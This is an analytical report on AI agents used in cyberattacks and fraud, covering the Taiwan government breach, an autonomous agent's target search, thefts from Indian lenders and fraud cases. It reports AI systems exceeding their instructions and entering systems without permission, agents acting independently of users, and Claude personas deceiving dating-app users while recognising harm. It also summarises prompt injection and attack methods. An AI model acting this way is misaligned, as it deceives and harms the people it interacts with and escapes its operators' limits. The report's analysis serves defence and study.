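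SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports Dream's findings. Starting from one government web portal, the agents mapped 21 systems connected through a national single sign-on service, which lets staff use one login for many systems. They guessed predictable passwords to get into 85 accounts, 84 of which gave access to internal systems with no further check. They also found a testing feature, left on a live server, that let anyone in. The attackers took more than 2,500 personnel records.

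The agents seem to have made many of the intermediate decisions themselves. For example, they followed a link from the portal to public documentation for the login service and downloaded sample code to search it for flaws. That search produced no working attack, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), and the breaches came from more ordinary faults in the servers. Between attacks, the agents searched public databases for techniques that suited the government's software and used what they found in the next wave.

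The agents also rejected seven of their own findings as false, including a supposed database flaw that was really a mail server timing out. People had to catch such mistakes in GTG-1002, so this would be an important advance. But the evidence for it comes from the system's own records, and a model that can invent findings could also invent the checks on them. The system also forecast that the cracked accounts had a 99% chance of opening internal systems. Nearly all of them did, but because the internal systems all trusted the common login, this was closer to one correct prediction than to 84.

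People selected the target, set the goal and built the system. Cris Thomas of the code-security company Semgrep made this point in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026), saying "a capable operator" was in charge. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes Dream itself calling the attack "near-autonomous" and writing that a system this good needs careful adjustment. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Dream claimed that the agents worked without human direction "at each step", which leaves room for direction at some steps.

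It is less clear who then decided to target a nuclear safety agency, government suppliers and at least seven energy companies. Tenable attributes the decision to the agents, while Dream, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, attributes it to "the attacker". That passage describes scanning these organisations for weaknesses, not breaking into them.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed on 13 August that it had detected attacks on government agencies in July. It said the attacks combined conventional hacking with AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). Neither Focus Taiwan nor Blanchard and Satter report that the ministry endorsed Dream's figures or called the attack autonomous, but Tenable says the ministry confirmed a "near-autonomous" attack. Dream is the only source for the degree of autonomy,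 and it declined to share its data with Reuters.

### The agent that chose its own targets

On 7 May 2026, an AI agent searched for victims after a single instruction, according to a session log that Unit 42 recovered. The agent's operator, a Chinese-speaking hacker known as knaithe, had connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent and sent it tasks through Telegram. Unit 42 published its analysis of the log on 30 July.

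The agent first chose a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded a public exploit, found 84 Langflow servers on the internet and identified one running a vulnerable version. The exploit also needed either a setting that logs visitors in automatically or the identifier of a publicly shared workflow, but the server offered neither. The agent concluded that Langflow was not worth more effort and looked for more widely used software.

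The agent compared ten families of products, searched for popular new exploits and settled on n8n, a program for automating office tasks. A search returned about 647,000 n8n servers worldwide, including 25,209 in China. The agent sampled about 100 of the Chinese servers, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. It then reread the exploit and noticed that the attack required an upload form that anyone could use without logging in, but the forms it had found required a login. The log ends after the agent scanned more than 50 further servers without finding a suitable one.

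The agent chose the software, the exploits and the victims, and changed its plan after failing. This meets the definition of an autonomous attack if the operator sent nothing beyond the first instruction. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) states that the operator gave one instruction and "walked away". Unit 42 writes only that it could not recover further input.

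The agent did not break into any of its targets. Working by hand, the operator took data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a product that manages network access, and ran commands on 11 Marimo servers. The university's account does not mention the Marimo servers. Across both methods, the operator went after more than 460 targets. A deleted file listed an unknown number of others, so the true number of victims may be higher.

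Unit 42 concludes that the agent narrowly failed and would have got into servers with weaker configurations. That is a fair warning to anyone with such a configuration, but the agent found no such server among those it examined. Unit 42 also estimates that the agent did "hundreds of hours" of targeting work in minutes. That is hard to believe, because much of the work was searching the internet and checking software versions on about 40 machines, which a person with a simple script could also do quickly.

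### Comparing the cases and the claims to be first

The order in the table is approximate, since investigators did not measure autonomy in the same way.

| Case | What agents decided | What people decided | Result | Main witness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate owners, January–February 2026 | Attack plans and some target rankings | Goals and most actions | More than 600 devices breached | AWS, with separate research on the same server | Mostly AI-assisted |
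| Mexican agencies, December 2025–February 2026 | Some steps inside networks | Targets and manual steps | Nine agencies breached | Gambit, with Dragos on the water utility | AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated |
| GTG-20006, governments and drone makers, reported September 2026 | Rebuilding of tools and routine data collection | Each target | Identity records and mailboxes stolen | Anthropic, with partial support from Microsoft | AI-orchestrated |
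| Unnamed Marimo user, 10 May 2026 | Probably the steps after the break-in | Unknown | Internal database copied | Sysdig alone | Probably AI-orchestrated |
| GTG-10007, about 50 organisations, reported September 2026 | Vulnerability research and division of tasks | System design and involvement in intrusions | Student and citizen records stolen | Anthropic alone | AI-orchestrated |
| GTG-50014, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029: companies and political bodies, reported September 2026 | Most steps against several victims | Targets, review and use of the results | Many victims breached, but no access to the unreleased Claude model | Anthropic alone | AI-orchestrated |
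| Taiwanese government, July 2026 | Techniques, routes and perhaps further targets | First target, goal and system design | 85 accounts breached | Dream; the ministry confirms a hybrid attack | AI-orchestrated, close to autonomous |
| Langflow and n8n servers, 7 May 2026 | Products, exploits and victims | The initial task | No break-in | Unit 42 alone | Autonomous, as far as the log goes |

Reports describe several of these cases as the first of their kind. SecureWorld's headline calls the Taiwan attack the first confirmed fully autonomous attack on a government, but Dream called it near-autonomous and the ministry called it a hybrid. CyberScoop describes it as the first publicly known autonomous AI hack to hit a government target. CyberScoop's claim depends on excluding GTG-1002, which breached government agencies in 2025 with Claude doing most of the hands-on work, and the Mexican case,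 in which Claude Code ran most of the commands.

TechRadar's *World first autonomous end-to-end AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* makes a similar claim, but quotes an expert who thought the agents had "invented nothing new". The session that Unit 42 recovered was more autonomous and took place two months earlier, but it failed. If only successful attacks count, the claim that the Taiwan attack was first is stronger, though it still relies on data that Dream has not published.

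Sysdig more plausibly claims only that the Marimo case was the first time its own team had captured an intrusion driven by an AI agent. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd told SecureWorld that the Taiwan attack was only the first of its kind on a government that "we've heard about". Investigators publish months after an attack, if at all, so the order of announcements is weak evidence of the order of attacks.

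### What stopped or slowed the agents

Ordinary security measures stopped many of the attempts that failed. A login requirement blocked the agent's attack on n8n, and patches and closed ports blocked the FortiGate attacker inside victims' networks. Successful attacks often depended on the absence of such measures. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, would have made the FortiGate passwords much less useful. In Taiwan, a separate check on the internal systems could have limited the damage from the 84 accounts that gave access to them.

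These defences worked because the agents mostly relied on known methods. According to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, cited by Paubox (2026), fewer than 2.5% of observations of AI-assisted malware development involved techniques with one known precedent or none. The WordPress exploit in GTG-50029 and the possible zero-days in GTG-10007 are exceptions. Patching cannot protect against a zero-day, but limiting what an intruder can reach still helps.

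AI developers also hindered the attacker. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules and that it had disabled an account it linked to knaithe. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed the operator towards DeepSeek. If so, the attacker lost a preferred tool but continued the campaign.

Some agents created problems for their operators. knaithe's agent responded to a Telegram command by starting a file server in the wrong folder, which exposed the operator's entire workspace. Unit 42 found the operation through this exposure.

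A failed attempt may delay an agent only briefly. In JADEPUFFER, a database extortion case that Sysdig documented, an agent tried to add a login but failed because a piece of software was missing. According to Tenable, the agent identified the cause and sent a corrected version within 31 seconds. The agent in the n8n case also recovered quickly from its first failure, but changing plans did not help when every form it found required a login.

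## Have AI-run attacks taken money from financial firms?

AI-run attacks have very probably taken money from financial firms, and the best evidence comes from India. In October and November 2026, two Indian government agencies warned that criminals with AI agents were breaking into lenders and payment firms and sending money out through the firms' own payment systems. Attackers in most earlier cases took data, but in India money is clearly missing, and several firms have reported how much they lost. How much of the work the AI agents did is less clear, because neither agency has published the evidence behind its warnings.

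### The warnings of October and November

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national cyber incident agency, issued its first alert about the thefts on 9 October, covering the misuse of payment APIs, including those that lenders use to pay out loans. The Reserve Bank of India had already warned banks about AI-accelerated threats more generally in an advisory on 27 April, according to KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI accelerated cyber threats and related safeguards* (2026).

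CERT-In updated the alert in early November. Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026) lists the targets as NBFCs (regulated non-bank lenders), digital lending platforms, other financial technology firms, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reports that the campaign had escalated significantly and that intruders were still getting into firms, including some that had acted on the earlier warnings. CNA's *India flags Chinese-linked AI tools in hacking campaign against financial firms* (2026) reports that CERT-In called the threat "active and ongoing".

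The update also introduced the name Crafty Falcon. IANS uses it for the campaign, while The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) uses it for a group of attackers. CERT-In has not identified the attackers, so the name could cover several groups that use the same tools and methods.

That same week, the Home Ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C) and CERT-In issued a joint advisory. According to Free Press Journal's *I4C, CERT-In Warn Banks And Fintech Firms Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks*, the advisory said outright that the thieves were using AI agents and that single cases involved several crore rupees. One crore (10 million) rupees is a little over $100,000.

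CERT-In's next advisory on the thefts, in mid-November, described a different method, in which attackers changed business records and approval arrangements and then let the normal payment process send the money. The Hacker News reports that the attackers took money from banks and other financial firms, and from technology companies that support government-linked payments or handle payouts to vendors and partners.

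### How the money left

Lenders often pay out loans automatically. Once a lender approves a loan, its software sends an instruction through a payment API and the bank transfers the money, usually without anyone at the bank reading the instruction. An intruder who gains access to that software can create payments that look like loans.

The attackers got in through unpatched software, badly configured servers and the web pages where customers file complaints, according to *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud* (Ranjan, 2026). IANS adds stolen credentials and test systems that a firm had left open to the internet. Once inside, the attackers looked for the system that pays money out. They tried small transfers first and moved on to larger ones if those worked.

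A bank might not object to an intruder's payments if they look like the account's usual business. On an ordinary day, Larkfield Savings' software might pay loans to 150 people, most of whom have never received money from Larkfield before. If an intruder adds 80 more recipients, the bank still sees a lender paying out loans, though the same 80 payments from a family's account would look very odd.

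The method described in the mid-November advisory did not require the attackers to access the payment API. Suppose Larkfield owes a supplier $40,000, and an intruder replaces the supplier's bank details in Larkfield's records with his own. A clerk then approves a genuine invoice, a manager confirms it, and the bank pays the thief. Both employees have followed the rules, so checking that two people approved the payment would not reveal the theft.

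These payments raised no alarm because the attackers worked through trusted systems and established approval procedures, so there was no strange program or unapproved payment to detect. CERT-In pointed to gaps in independent verification, reconciliation and the review of changes to business records. Firms checked whether someone had approved a payment but not whether someone had recently changed the record behind it.

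The Crafty Falcon attackers also made themselves harder to notice by striking at weekends and on holidays, when fewer people were watching, and by routing their traffic through outside services that the victims trusted. Afterwards, according to Ranjan, they deleted transaction records, which slowed the investigation and made the money harder to recover.

Some firms were attacked again because, according to CERT-In, they had not completely fixed the weaknesses already found. The agency gives no examples, but a firm might patch a server without cancelling a key that the intruder had already copied, or shut down one test system and overlook another. A firm that responded to the October alert by securing only its payment APIs would also have remained exposed to attacks that altered records. CERT-In has not linked the mid-November incidents to any particular group, so it is unclear whether the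 attackers changed their method because firms were responding.

### Losses and known victims

CERT-In has not published a total loss or a list of victims. The press most often cites an unofficial figure of more than 300 crore rupees, somewhat over $30 million. Mathrubhumi's *Chinese hackers attack small financial institutions* (2026), a Malayalam report on attacks against small non-banking financial companies (NBFCs), gave this figure on 29 October. On 16 November, Madhyamam's *Cyber fraudsters target non-banking financial institutions* (2026) gave the same total for the previous three months. Two separate counts made 18 days apart would probably have differed, so both newspapers may have relied on one earlier estimate.

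In the Delhi area, 12 non-banking financial companies (NBFCs) lost more than 65 crore rupees in three months, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran's report *साइबर ठगों के निशाने पर फाइनेंस कंपनियां*. That is an average of about 5.4 crore rupees each, or roughly $600,000.

Three firms with publicly known losses lost similar amounts. The first is Spandana Sphoorty, which makes small loans to people with low incomes. On Sunday 1 November, thieves made unauthorised payments from one of its bank accounts, according to Business Standard's *Spandana Sphoorty reports ₹7.8 crore cyber fraud involving 82 accounts* (2026). They sent 78 million rupees (₹7.8 crore) to 82 accounts, an average of about 950,000 rupees ($10,000) each.

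According to Prokerala's *Spandana Sphoorty reports Rs 7.8 crore cyber fraud* (2026), Spandana shut down the affected services, asked its bank to reverse the payments and freeze the receiving accounts, and prepared an insurance claim. The theft equalled more than 40% of the group's latest quarterly profit. But Spandana manages assets of Rs 5,364 crore, so the loss did not threaten its survival.

The second is Keerthana Finserve, a non-banking financial company in Hyderabad, which lost 7.9 crore within an hour, according to Andhrajyothy's Telugu report *Cyber fraud in Hyderabad* (2026). The third, Niyogin Fintech, lost 5.23 crore through its portal at AU Small Finance Bank. Apraj reports in *Cyber Fraudsters Hack Fintech Firm’s Network* that the thieves made 21 payments to accounts at nine banks and that Niyogin discovered the payments during a reconciliation audit. Police have opened a case.

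These thefts fit the pattern in the warnings, but that does not prove that the same attackers or AI agents carried them out. Spandana's disclosure did not mention AI, and no clear public evidence links AI agents to the other two cases. Together the three firms lost about 21 crore. Even if all three cases belong to the campaign, most of the reported losses have no publicly named victim.

IANS listed two larger lenders, State Bank of India and AU Small Finance Bank, alongside Spandana among those recently attacked. But the State Bank case was a leak of 3,897 customers' details, according to Tamil Murasu's Tamil-language report *Cyber intrusion at SBI bank* (2026). AU was investigating a possible leak from an outside platform that held data on vehicle loan customers, and it said its own systems were unaffected, according to Prokerala's *AU Small Finance Bank probes alleged data leak* (2026).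 Neither case was a payment theft, so neither should count as evidence that agents have taken money from large banks.

### The evidence that agents took part

CERT-In identified four tools that Crafty Falcon used: ARTEX, PentAGI, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI. All four are made for penetration testing, in which a firm lets someone attack its systems to find weaknesses. According to IANS, such tools can write attack scripts for a particular target, adapt malicious software to the system's responses and carry out large parts of an attack with little human help. The tools were publicly available, so the thieves did not need to build their own agent framework as the GTG-1002 spies had.

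They may not have needed much money either. InternetUA's *Хакери атакували індійські фінансові установи за допомогою китайського ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, describes a separate campaign in which an attacker combined Cairn with DeepSeek and Claude Code to break into the websites of more than 100 companies in four countries, at a cost of about $5,000. A theft the size of Spandana's would cover that cost well over a hundred times. But breaking into a website is much easier than moving money out of a lender, so a successful theft may cost far more.

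Mathrubhumi's headline goes further than the evidence in blaming Chinese hackers for the thefts. Researchers link at least two of the four tools to China, but anyone could have obtained the tools, and CERT-In did not allege that any state had coordinated the attacks. ARTEX's developer restricted access in October, after reports tied the tool to attacks on South Korean banks. This may keep out new users but would probably do little to stop attackers who already have copies.

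In an advisory quoted by The Hacker News, CERT-In wrote that agent tools had cut the time between first access and final impact "from days to a few hours". This gives a firm less time to notice an intruder before he finds the payment system. An attack that starts on a Saturday evening could be over long before staff return on Monday.

CERT-In has not published the timings behind this finding or said which earlier attacks took days. The Keerthana case doesn't show how long a whole attack takes, because the hour in that report is only the time it took for the money to leave, and the thieves may have been inside the company's systems for much longer.

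Speed alone is also weak evidence that an agent took part. The named tools are better evidence, particularly if investigators found traces of them on the victims' machines, but CERT-In has not explained how it identified them. It wrote that groups of agents worked in parallel for hours to days, "consistent with the documented multi-agent capability of these tools", which suggests investigators compared traces of the attacks with what the tools are known to do. That method would be reasonable but less conclusive than logs of the agents at work, which investigators had in the Taiwanese case.

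I4C's agreement adds little independent support because I4C and CERT-In issued the advisory together. According to InternetUA, the American security company CrowdStrike separately reported that attackers had used ARTEX against South Korean banks since late September, and that a China-linked group had used it to spy on more than 200 organisations. This report makes it more believable that criminals in India used ARTEX, but doesn't confirm it.

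The evidence is weakest for the thefts that relied on altered records. CERT-In called those attacks AI-assisted, but its detailed findings about agents came from separate threat-hunting, in which investigators search networks for intruders that have not triggered an alarm. These searches covered businesses, government, universities, research bodies and technology firms. CERT-In also disclosed that some AI agents "under research and evaluation" had exceeded their instructions and entered systems without permission. Signs of an agent on a company's network therefore do not always mean that a thief was using it.

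Even so, CERT-In had access to victims that outside researchers did not, and it named specific tools. AI agents more likely than not did much of the hacking in at least some of the thefts. Those attacks were probably AI-orchestrated, because someone had to decide to rob lenders and supply the accounts that would receive the money. Neither agency has described how often people stepped in, so there is no good basis for calling the thefts autonomous. Investigators could answer many of these questions by examining a seized computer, but police do not appear to have announced any arrests.

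### Cybercartel and reports from other countries

Outside India, the evidence that agents have taken money from financial firms is much weaker. On 21 October 2026, the technology news site The Information reported on Cybercartel, a Latin American hacking group that uses AI agents. *Breaking news* (Marcus, 2026) treats the case as a sign that criminals don't need frontier models to do serious harm. The tools in India also support this, since Cairn can run with a model such as DeepSeek. But Marcus's argument does not establish that Cybercartel's agents stole money from a bank.

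Marcus also cited an Axios report of 22 October about AI agents and US banks, under a headline saying that the banks "are taking hits". The passage he quotes is more cautious, describing alarmed bank executives hurrying to restrict access to their systems. Unauthorised access is serious, but it does not by itself mean that money was stolen. This also applies to the attacks on South Korean banks, for which the public accounts mention no stolen money.

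Marcus's list of warnings includes a $25 million fraud in Hong Kong, in which criminals used deepfake video to impersonate people and trick an employee into making the payments. AI helped the criminals steal, but no AI agent broke into a payment system.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft of 2016

Criminals could rob a bank through its own payment channels long before AI agents existed. Banks send one another payment instructions over a messaging network called SWIFT. In February 2016, thieves used the SWIFT connection of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, to send 35 false instructions worth about $951 million to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank kept some of its dollars. US prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer over the attack.

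The preparation took about a year. The attackers sent malicious emails to Bangladesh Bank employees in early 2015, got into the bank's network and eventually reached the computers connected to SWIFT. In May 2015, accomplices opened accounts under false names at a bank branch in Manila, then left them almost unused for nine months.

The theft resembles the Indian cases in several ways. The thieves sent their instructions through a genuine channel, with valid credentials. They struck as the weekend began in Bangladesh, and a public holiday in the Philippines then delayed the response there. Their malware deleted records of the transfers and interfered with the printer that normally produced paper copies, so the staff in Dhaka took days to understand what had happened.

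Luck limited the loss. The New York Fed carried out five instructions, worth $101 million, and held back the other 30, by most accounts because the Manila branch was on Jupiter Street and "Jupiter" appeared in the name of a company under US sanctions. One of the five payments, for $20 million, was meant for a charity in Sri Lanka. The thieves had misspelled "foundation" in its name, so a bank handling the transfer questioned it, and Bangladesh recovered the money. The remaining $81 million reached Manila, and much of it disappeared into casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not yet cover. By the end of 2016, the Philippines had returned about $15 million.

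The Bangladesh thieves took roughly 90 times as much as Spandana lost, and more than twice the reported total for all the Indian victims. No publicly known bank theft by AI agents has yet reached that scale.

The difference between a year of preparation and a few hours should not be credited to AI, because the targets were so different. Bangladesh Bank's attackers had to learn how a central bank used SWIFT, while a small lender with an exposed test system and automatic payouts is a much easier target. CERT-In's own comparison is with attacks that took days. A fair test would compare thefts from similar lenders carried out with and without AI agents, but no public data make that possible.

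### Receiving the money and cashing it out

According to I4C, the thieves in India sent the money to mule accounts, which are bank accounts that criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money. The account may belong to someone who lends it out for a fee, or a criminal may have opened it with another person's documents. The money then moved through two Indian payment systems, the Immediate Payment Service (IMPS), which transfers money at once, and National Electronic Funds Transfer (NEFT), which settles payments in frequent batches. Both operate at weekends, so thieves can move money on a Sunday.

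Hacking tools do little to increase the supply of such accounts. Spandana's 7.8 crore went to 82 of them. At that rate, thieves would need more than 3,000 accounts to receive the 300 crore reported in the press. The Niyogin thieves sent larger payments, and at their rate it would take about 1,200 accounts if each payment went to a different one. The thieves may have used some accounts more than once, but they can't use an account after a bank freezes it.

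Someone has to find the account holders, pay them and trust them not to keep the money. Each additional person is a potential witness, and the police can investigate the name on every account, even if it is false. AI agents might help with some of this work, for example by recruiting account holders online or tracking transfers, but neither Indian agency has reported this. The Bangladesh thieves had their accounts ready nine months before the theft, and a faster break-in would not have made those accounts easier to obtain.

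Faster hacking makes it more urgent to freeze the accounts. If a firm doesn't detect an intruder before the payments leave, its best remaining chance is to stop the money before someone withdraws it or moves it out of the banking system. Spandana asked its bank to freeze all 82 accounts and promised to tell investors how much it recovered.

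## How are AI agents used to defraud bank customers and staff?

AI agents now hold long conversations with victims on a large scale, but in the fraud cases published so far, people and ordinary software collected the money. Much AI-enabled fraud involves no agent. A criminal uses a model to write a message, copy a voice or fake a face, and does the rest himself. He tricks a person or gets a fake past an identity check, so unlike the thieves who broke into Indian payment systems, he doesn't need to hack anything.

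### The steps of a fraud

Suppose a fraudster sets out to steal the savings of Meera, an imaginary customer of Larkfield Savings. He first chooses her, perhaps from stolen data that shows where she banks. He then contacts her by text, phone or dating app, posing as someone she would trust, such as a Larkfield employee or a new boyfriend.

The fraudster can persuade Meera to send the money herself, which UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts as authorised fraud. Or he can talk her into revealing her password and a one-time code, take over her account and make the payment himself, which is unauthorised fraud. In both cases he needs an account to receive the money, which he may open in a false name, and has to move the money on before a bank freezes it.

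### The Arup deepfake of 2024

Fraudsters can also target employees who can make payments. In January 2024, a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the chief financial officer. The worker suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with the finance chief and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person. The worker sent HK$200 million (about $25 million) in 15 transfers to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

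Hong Kong police believed the criminals had prepared the fakes in advance from public video. The figures on the call gave orders but hardly interacted with the worker. People planned and ran the fraud, using AI to produce the faces and voices. The worker could probably have exposed it by phoning the finance chief on a known number.

### Fraud cases in Anthropic's reports

Most of the fraud cases that Anthropic (2025) described that August were services for other criminals. One Russian-speaking criminal connected Claude to files that malware had collected from infected computers. Claude sorted the websites each victim visited and built a profile of the victim's habits, which could help a fraudster decide whom to target. A Spanish-speaking criminal used Claude Code to maintain an invitation-only shop that checked and resold stolen credit cards.

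Another service was a Telegram bot for romance scammers, with more than 10,000 monthly users. It offered several AI models and advertised Claude as the one with a "high EQ" (emotional intelligence). Scammers could ask it for compliments to send to victims, or for persuasive replies in languages they spoke badly. The AI only assisted, and the scammers still managed the relationships. The fourth case was a service selling synthetic identities, but Anthropic's report repeats the card shop's details under that heading and includes almost nothing about how the service worked.

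The same report describes North Korean workers who used Claude to invent careers, pass job interviews and do the work at American technology companies, all to earn salaries for the North Korean state. Anthropic doesn't name a bank among the employers, but the same deception at a bank would give an impostor a real staff login.

By April 2026, a China-based studio that Anthropic calls GTG-15001 had automated conversations with users of its dating apps. It ran more than 20 of these apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users. At one message a minute for eight hours a day, that would be full-time work for about 350 people.

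The personas were instructed never to admit that they were automated, and they led each user through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. Users paid for in-app coins to keep chatting. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to take live video calls and follow users on social media. Another AI model suggested replies for them to send. The studio used several companies' models but still hired people for live video, which suggests that deepfakes were not yet convincing or cheap enough for live calls.

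These personas were simpler than the agents used in hacking. They replied without human approval, but the studio had written the sequence, and the apps collected the payments. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm to users in its reasoning but stayed in character. Some of these users had disclosed serious illness or distress.

Anthropic does not say how much users lost, and selling chat credits takes their money slowly. The method would be more dangerous in a romance or investment scam, where fraudsters may spend weeks gaining a victim's trust before asking for a large transfer. Long conversations used to limit how many victims one scammer could handle, and GTG-15001 largely removed that limit.

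Break-ins can also supply the data for fraud. A suspected member of the ShinyHunters extortion group used Claude to develop a shop for stolen payment-card records. The shop included a map of the victims' addresses.

### Deepfakes in identity checks

A bank that opens accounts online has to verify applicants' identities, a process called "know your customer" (KYC). In India, an employee can do this over a video call (Video-KYC). Automated systems compare the applicant's face with an identity document and often add a liveness check, in which the applicant may have to blink or turn their head to show that the camera isn't pointed at a photograph.

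In June 2026, India's I4C warned that criminals could use deepfakes to get past all of these checks and the procedures for recovering a locked account. According to Outlook Money's *Centre Warns Of AI-Driven Identity Fraud Risks In Financial Sector*, the criminals meet people through job sites, dating sites and messaging apps, and persuade them to look into a camera, turn their heads, blink or speak. Liveness checks require the same actions, so a fake job interview can supply good material for a deepfake. The Pioneer's *Centre warns of AI-driven cyber fraud threats targeting financial systems, issues advisory* reports that the agency told banks to improve deepfake detection and new-customer checks.

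I4C added its warning was not evidence of a breach at any particular institution. The advisory describes a method but doesn't show how often it works. Outlook Money also cites a 280% rise in deepfake incidents in India, but the figure is from early 2024 and comes from Sumsub, which sells identity checks.

A criminal could use a deepfake to get through account recovery and steal a customer's savings, or to open a mule account in another person's name. If deepfakes let one person open dozens of mule accounts, thieves like those in India would need to recruit fewer account holders.

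The fraud-detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write in a foreword to UK Finance's report that criminals already use deepfakes when opening accounts. They don't say how many cases there are, and they have detection products to sell. They predict that agents are "likely the next force multiplier" for criminals.

### Which steps agents run

| Step | Known use of AI | Do agents run it? |
|---|---|---|
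| Choosing victims | Claude profiled people from stolen computer data | Partly, though a person still decides whom to defraud |
| Making contact | Personas chatted with users of dating apps | Yes, in GTG-15001 |
| Impersonation | Text conversations, cloned voices and deepfake video | Yes for text, but people directed the known voice and video frauds |
| Opening or taking over an account | Deepfakes aimed at identity checks | No public case, only AI-made images, voice and video |
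| Moving the money | None reported in these frauds | No public case |

Agents can also contact targets by email. In GTG-20006, the Russian espionage operation, AI-driven workflows registered web addresses, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The operators wanted intelligence, but a fraudster could use a similar system to collect bank passwords.

The last two rows have no public cases. This is weak evidence that agents never do this work, because AI developers and banks each see only part of a fraud.

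### Fraud losses

IC3 (2026), the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, tried to count AI-linked fraud in a separate section of its latest annual report, which covers 2025. According to PPC Land, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI and involved losses of more than $893 million, about 4% of the $20.877 billion in total reported losses. The average loss in an AI-linked complaint was roughly $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

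IC3 uses "AI Related" to label the tool used in a crime, and adds the label after someone has chosen a crime type such as investment fraud or extortion. The FBI told The Register, in a statement quoted by Shadow AI Watch, that it identifies these complaints from victims' statements and keywords, and that the true number could be higher. Victims who didn't realize they were talking to a chatbot may not mention AI in their complaints.

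Keywords could also inflate the count, because a victim of a fake "AI trading" scheme might well mention AI even if the fraudsters never used it. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-linked losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. 2025 was the first year with a separate figure, so there is no earlier figure to show whether AI-enabled fraud is growing.

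British banks don't report AI-enabled fraud separately. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reports total fraud losses of £1.28 billion in 2025, up 4%. Authorised fraud rose by 19% to £576.4 million, while unauthorised fraud fell by 5% to £703.4 million. UK Finance sorts authorised fraud into eight types by what the victim believed was happening, such as a romance or a purchase, so a romance scam run by thousands of AI personas would go into the same category as one run by a single person.

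Losses rose for some types of scam and fell for others, a pattern that deepfakes alone do not easily explain. Losses from "CEO fraud", in which a criminal impersonates a senior manager as in the Arup case, fell to £5.6 million, the lowest since 2021. Arup alone lost more than three times as much. Losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff also fell, to £55.5 million, but losses from investment scams reached a record £221.5 million and those from romance scams a record £39.2 million.

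Those growing categories depend on long conversations, which AI could make cheaper. But UK Finance notes that victims may take years to recognise and report such scams, so many frauds recorded in 2025 began earlier. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* treats the fact that two-thirds of authorised fraud cases started online as a sign of AI. This is a poor inference, because fraudsters used fake adverts and social media profiles long before they had language models.

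Neither country's figures separate frauds in which an agent ran a whole conversation from those in which a chatbot corrected one email, so there is no reliable estimate of how much money victims lose to agent-run fraud.

### Unvetted agents in US bank accounts

In October 2026, major US banks were detecting unapproved AI agents in customers' accounts, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based largely on unnamed sources. In most cases, the customer had given the agent a password and permission to log in, which most banks prohibit. Some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. The report does not give the number of accounts involved or mention any stolen money.

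Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had not seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", but Mills's sources said the bank had begun blocking outside agents. Both statements can be true if the agents on its systems belonged to customers, or if the bank acted as a precaution.

A bank can find it very hard to tell a customer's AI agent from a thief's. Suppose Meera gives an agent the password for her bank, Larkfield, and asks it to pay her electricity bill. The agent might pay the bill correctly, misread it and pay ten times too much, or follow an instruction that a criminal has hidden in a web page. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises finance ministers and central banks, lists this last kind of manipulation, called prompt injection, among the risks of AI. A criminal might also steal Meera's password and give it to his own agent. In all four cases, Larkfield's systems record a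 correct password, the rapid actions of a program, and a payment.

Banks can often catch a thief who has the right password because he types, moves through the site or spends differently from the customer. An AI agent also behaves differently from the customer, even when it is doing what she asked. Larkfield would block Meera's agent if it blocked everything that looks automated, but relaxing the check would make fraud easier. Two industry leaders quoted in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) said that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

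Identifying the agent would solve only part of the problem, because Larkfield can't read the conversation in which Meera gave her instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) similarly notes that a bank may know what a shopping agent spent without knowing what the shopper authorised.

JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi have also restricted outside agents. According to Mills, most banks allow or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent view account information but not make payments. Budgeting apps such as Quicken already work this way. Read-only access would protect Meera's money from an agent's mistakes, but a thief's agent could still log in as Meera if it had her password.

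### Who bears the loss

If Meera is tricked into sending money herself, whether she gets it back depends largely on where she lives. British rules require banks to reimburse most individuals for this kind of fraud. UK Finance says victims got back 88% of the losses covered by the rules in the first year the rules applied. Across all authorised fraud in 2025, City AM puts reimbursement at £354.3 million, or about 61% of the money lost. The British rules do not cover large companies such as Arup. US law generally gives no such protection when the customer makes the payment.

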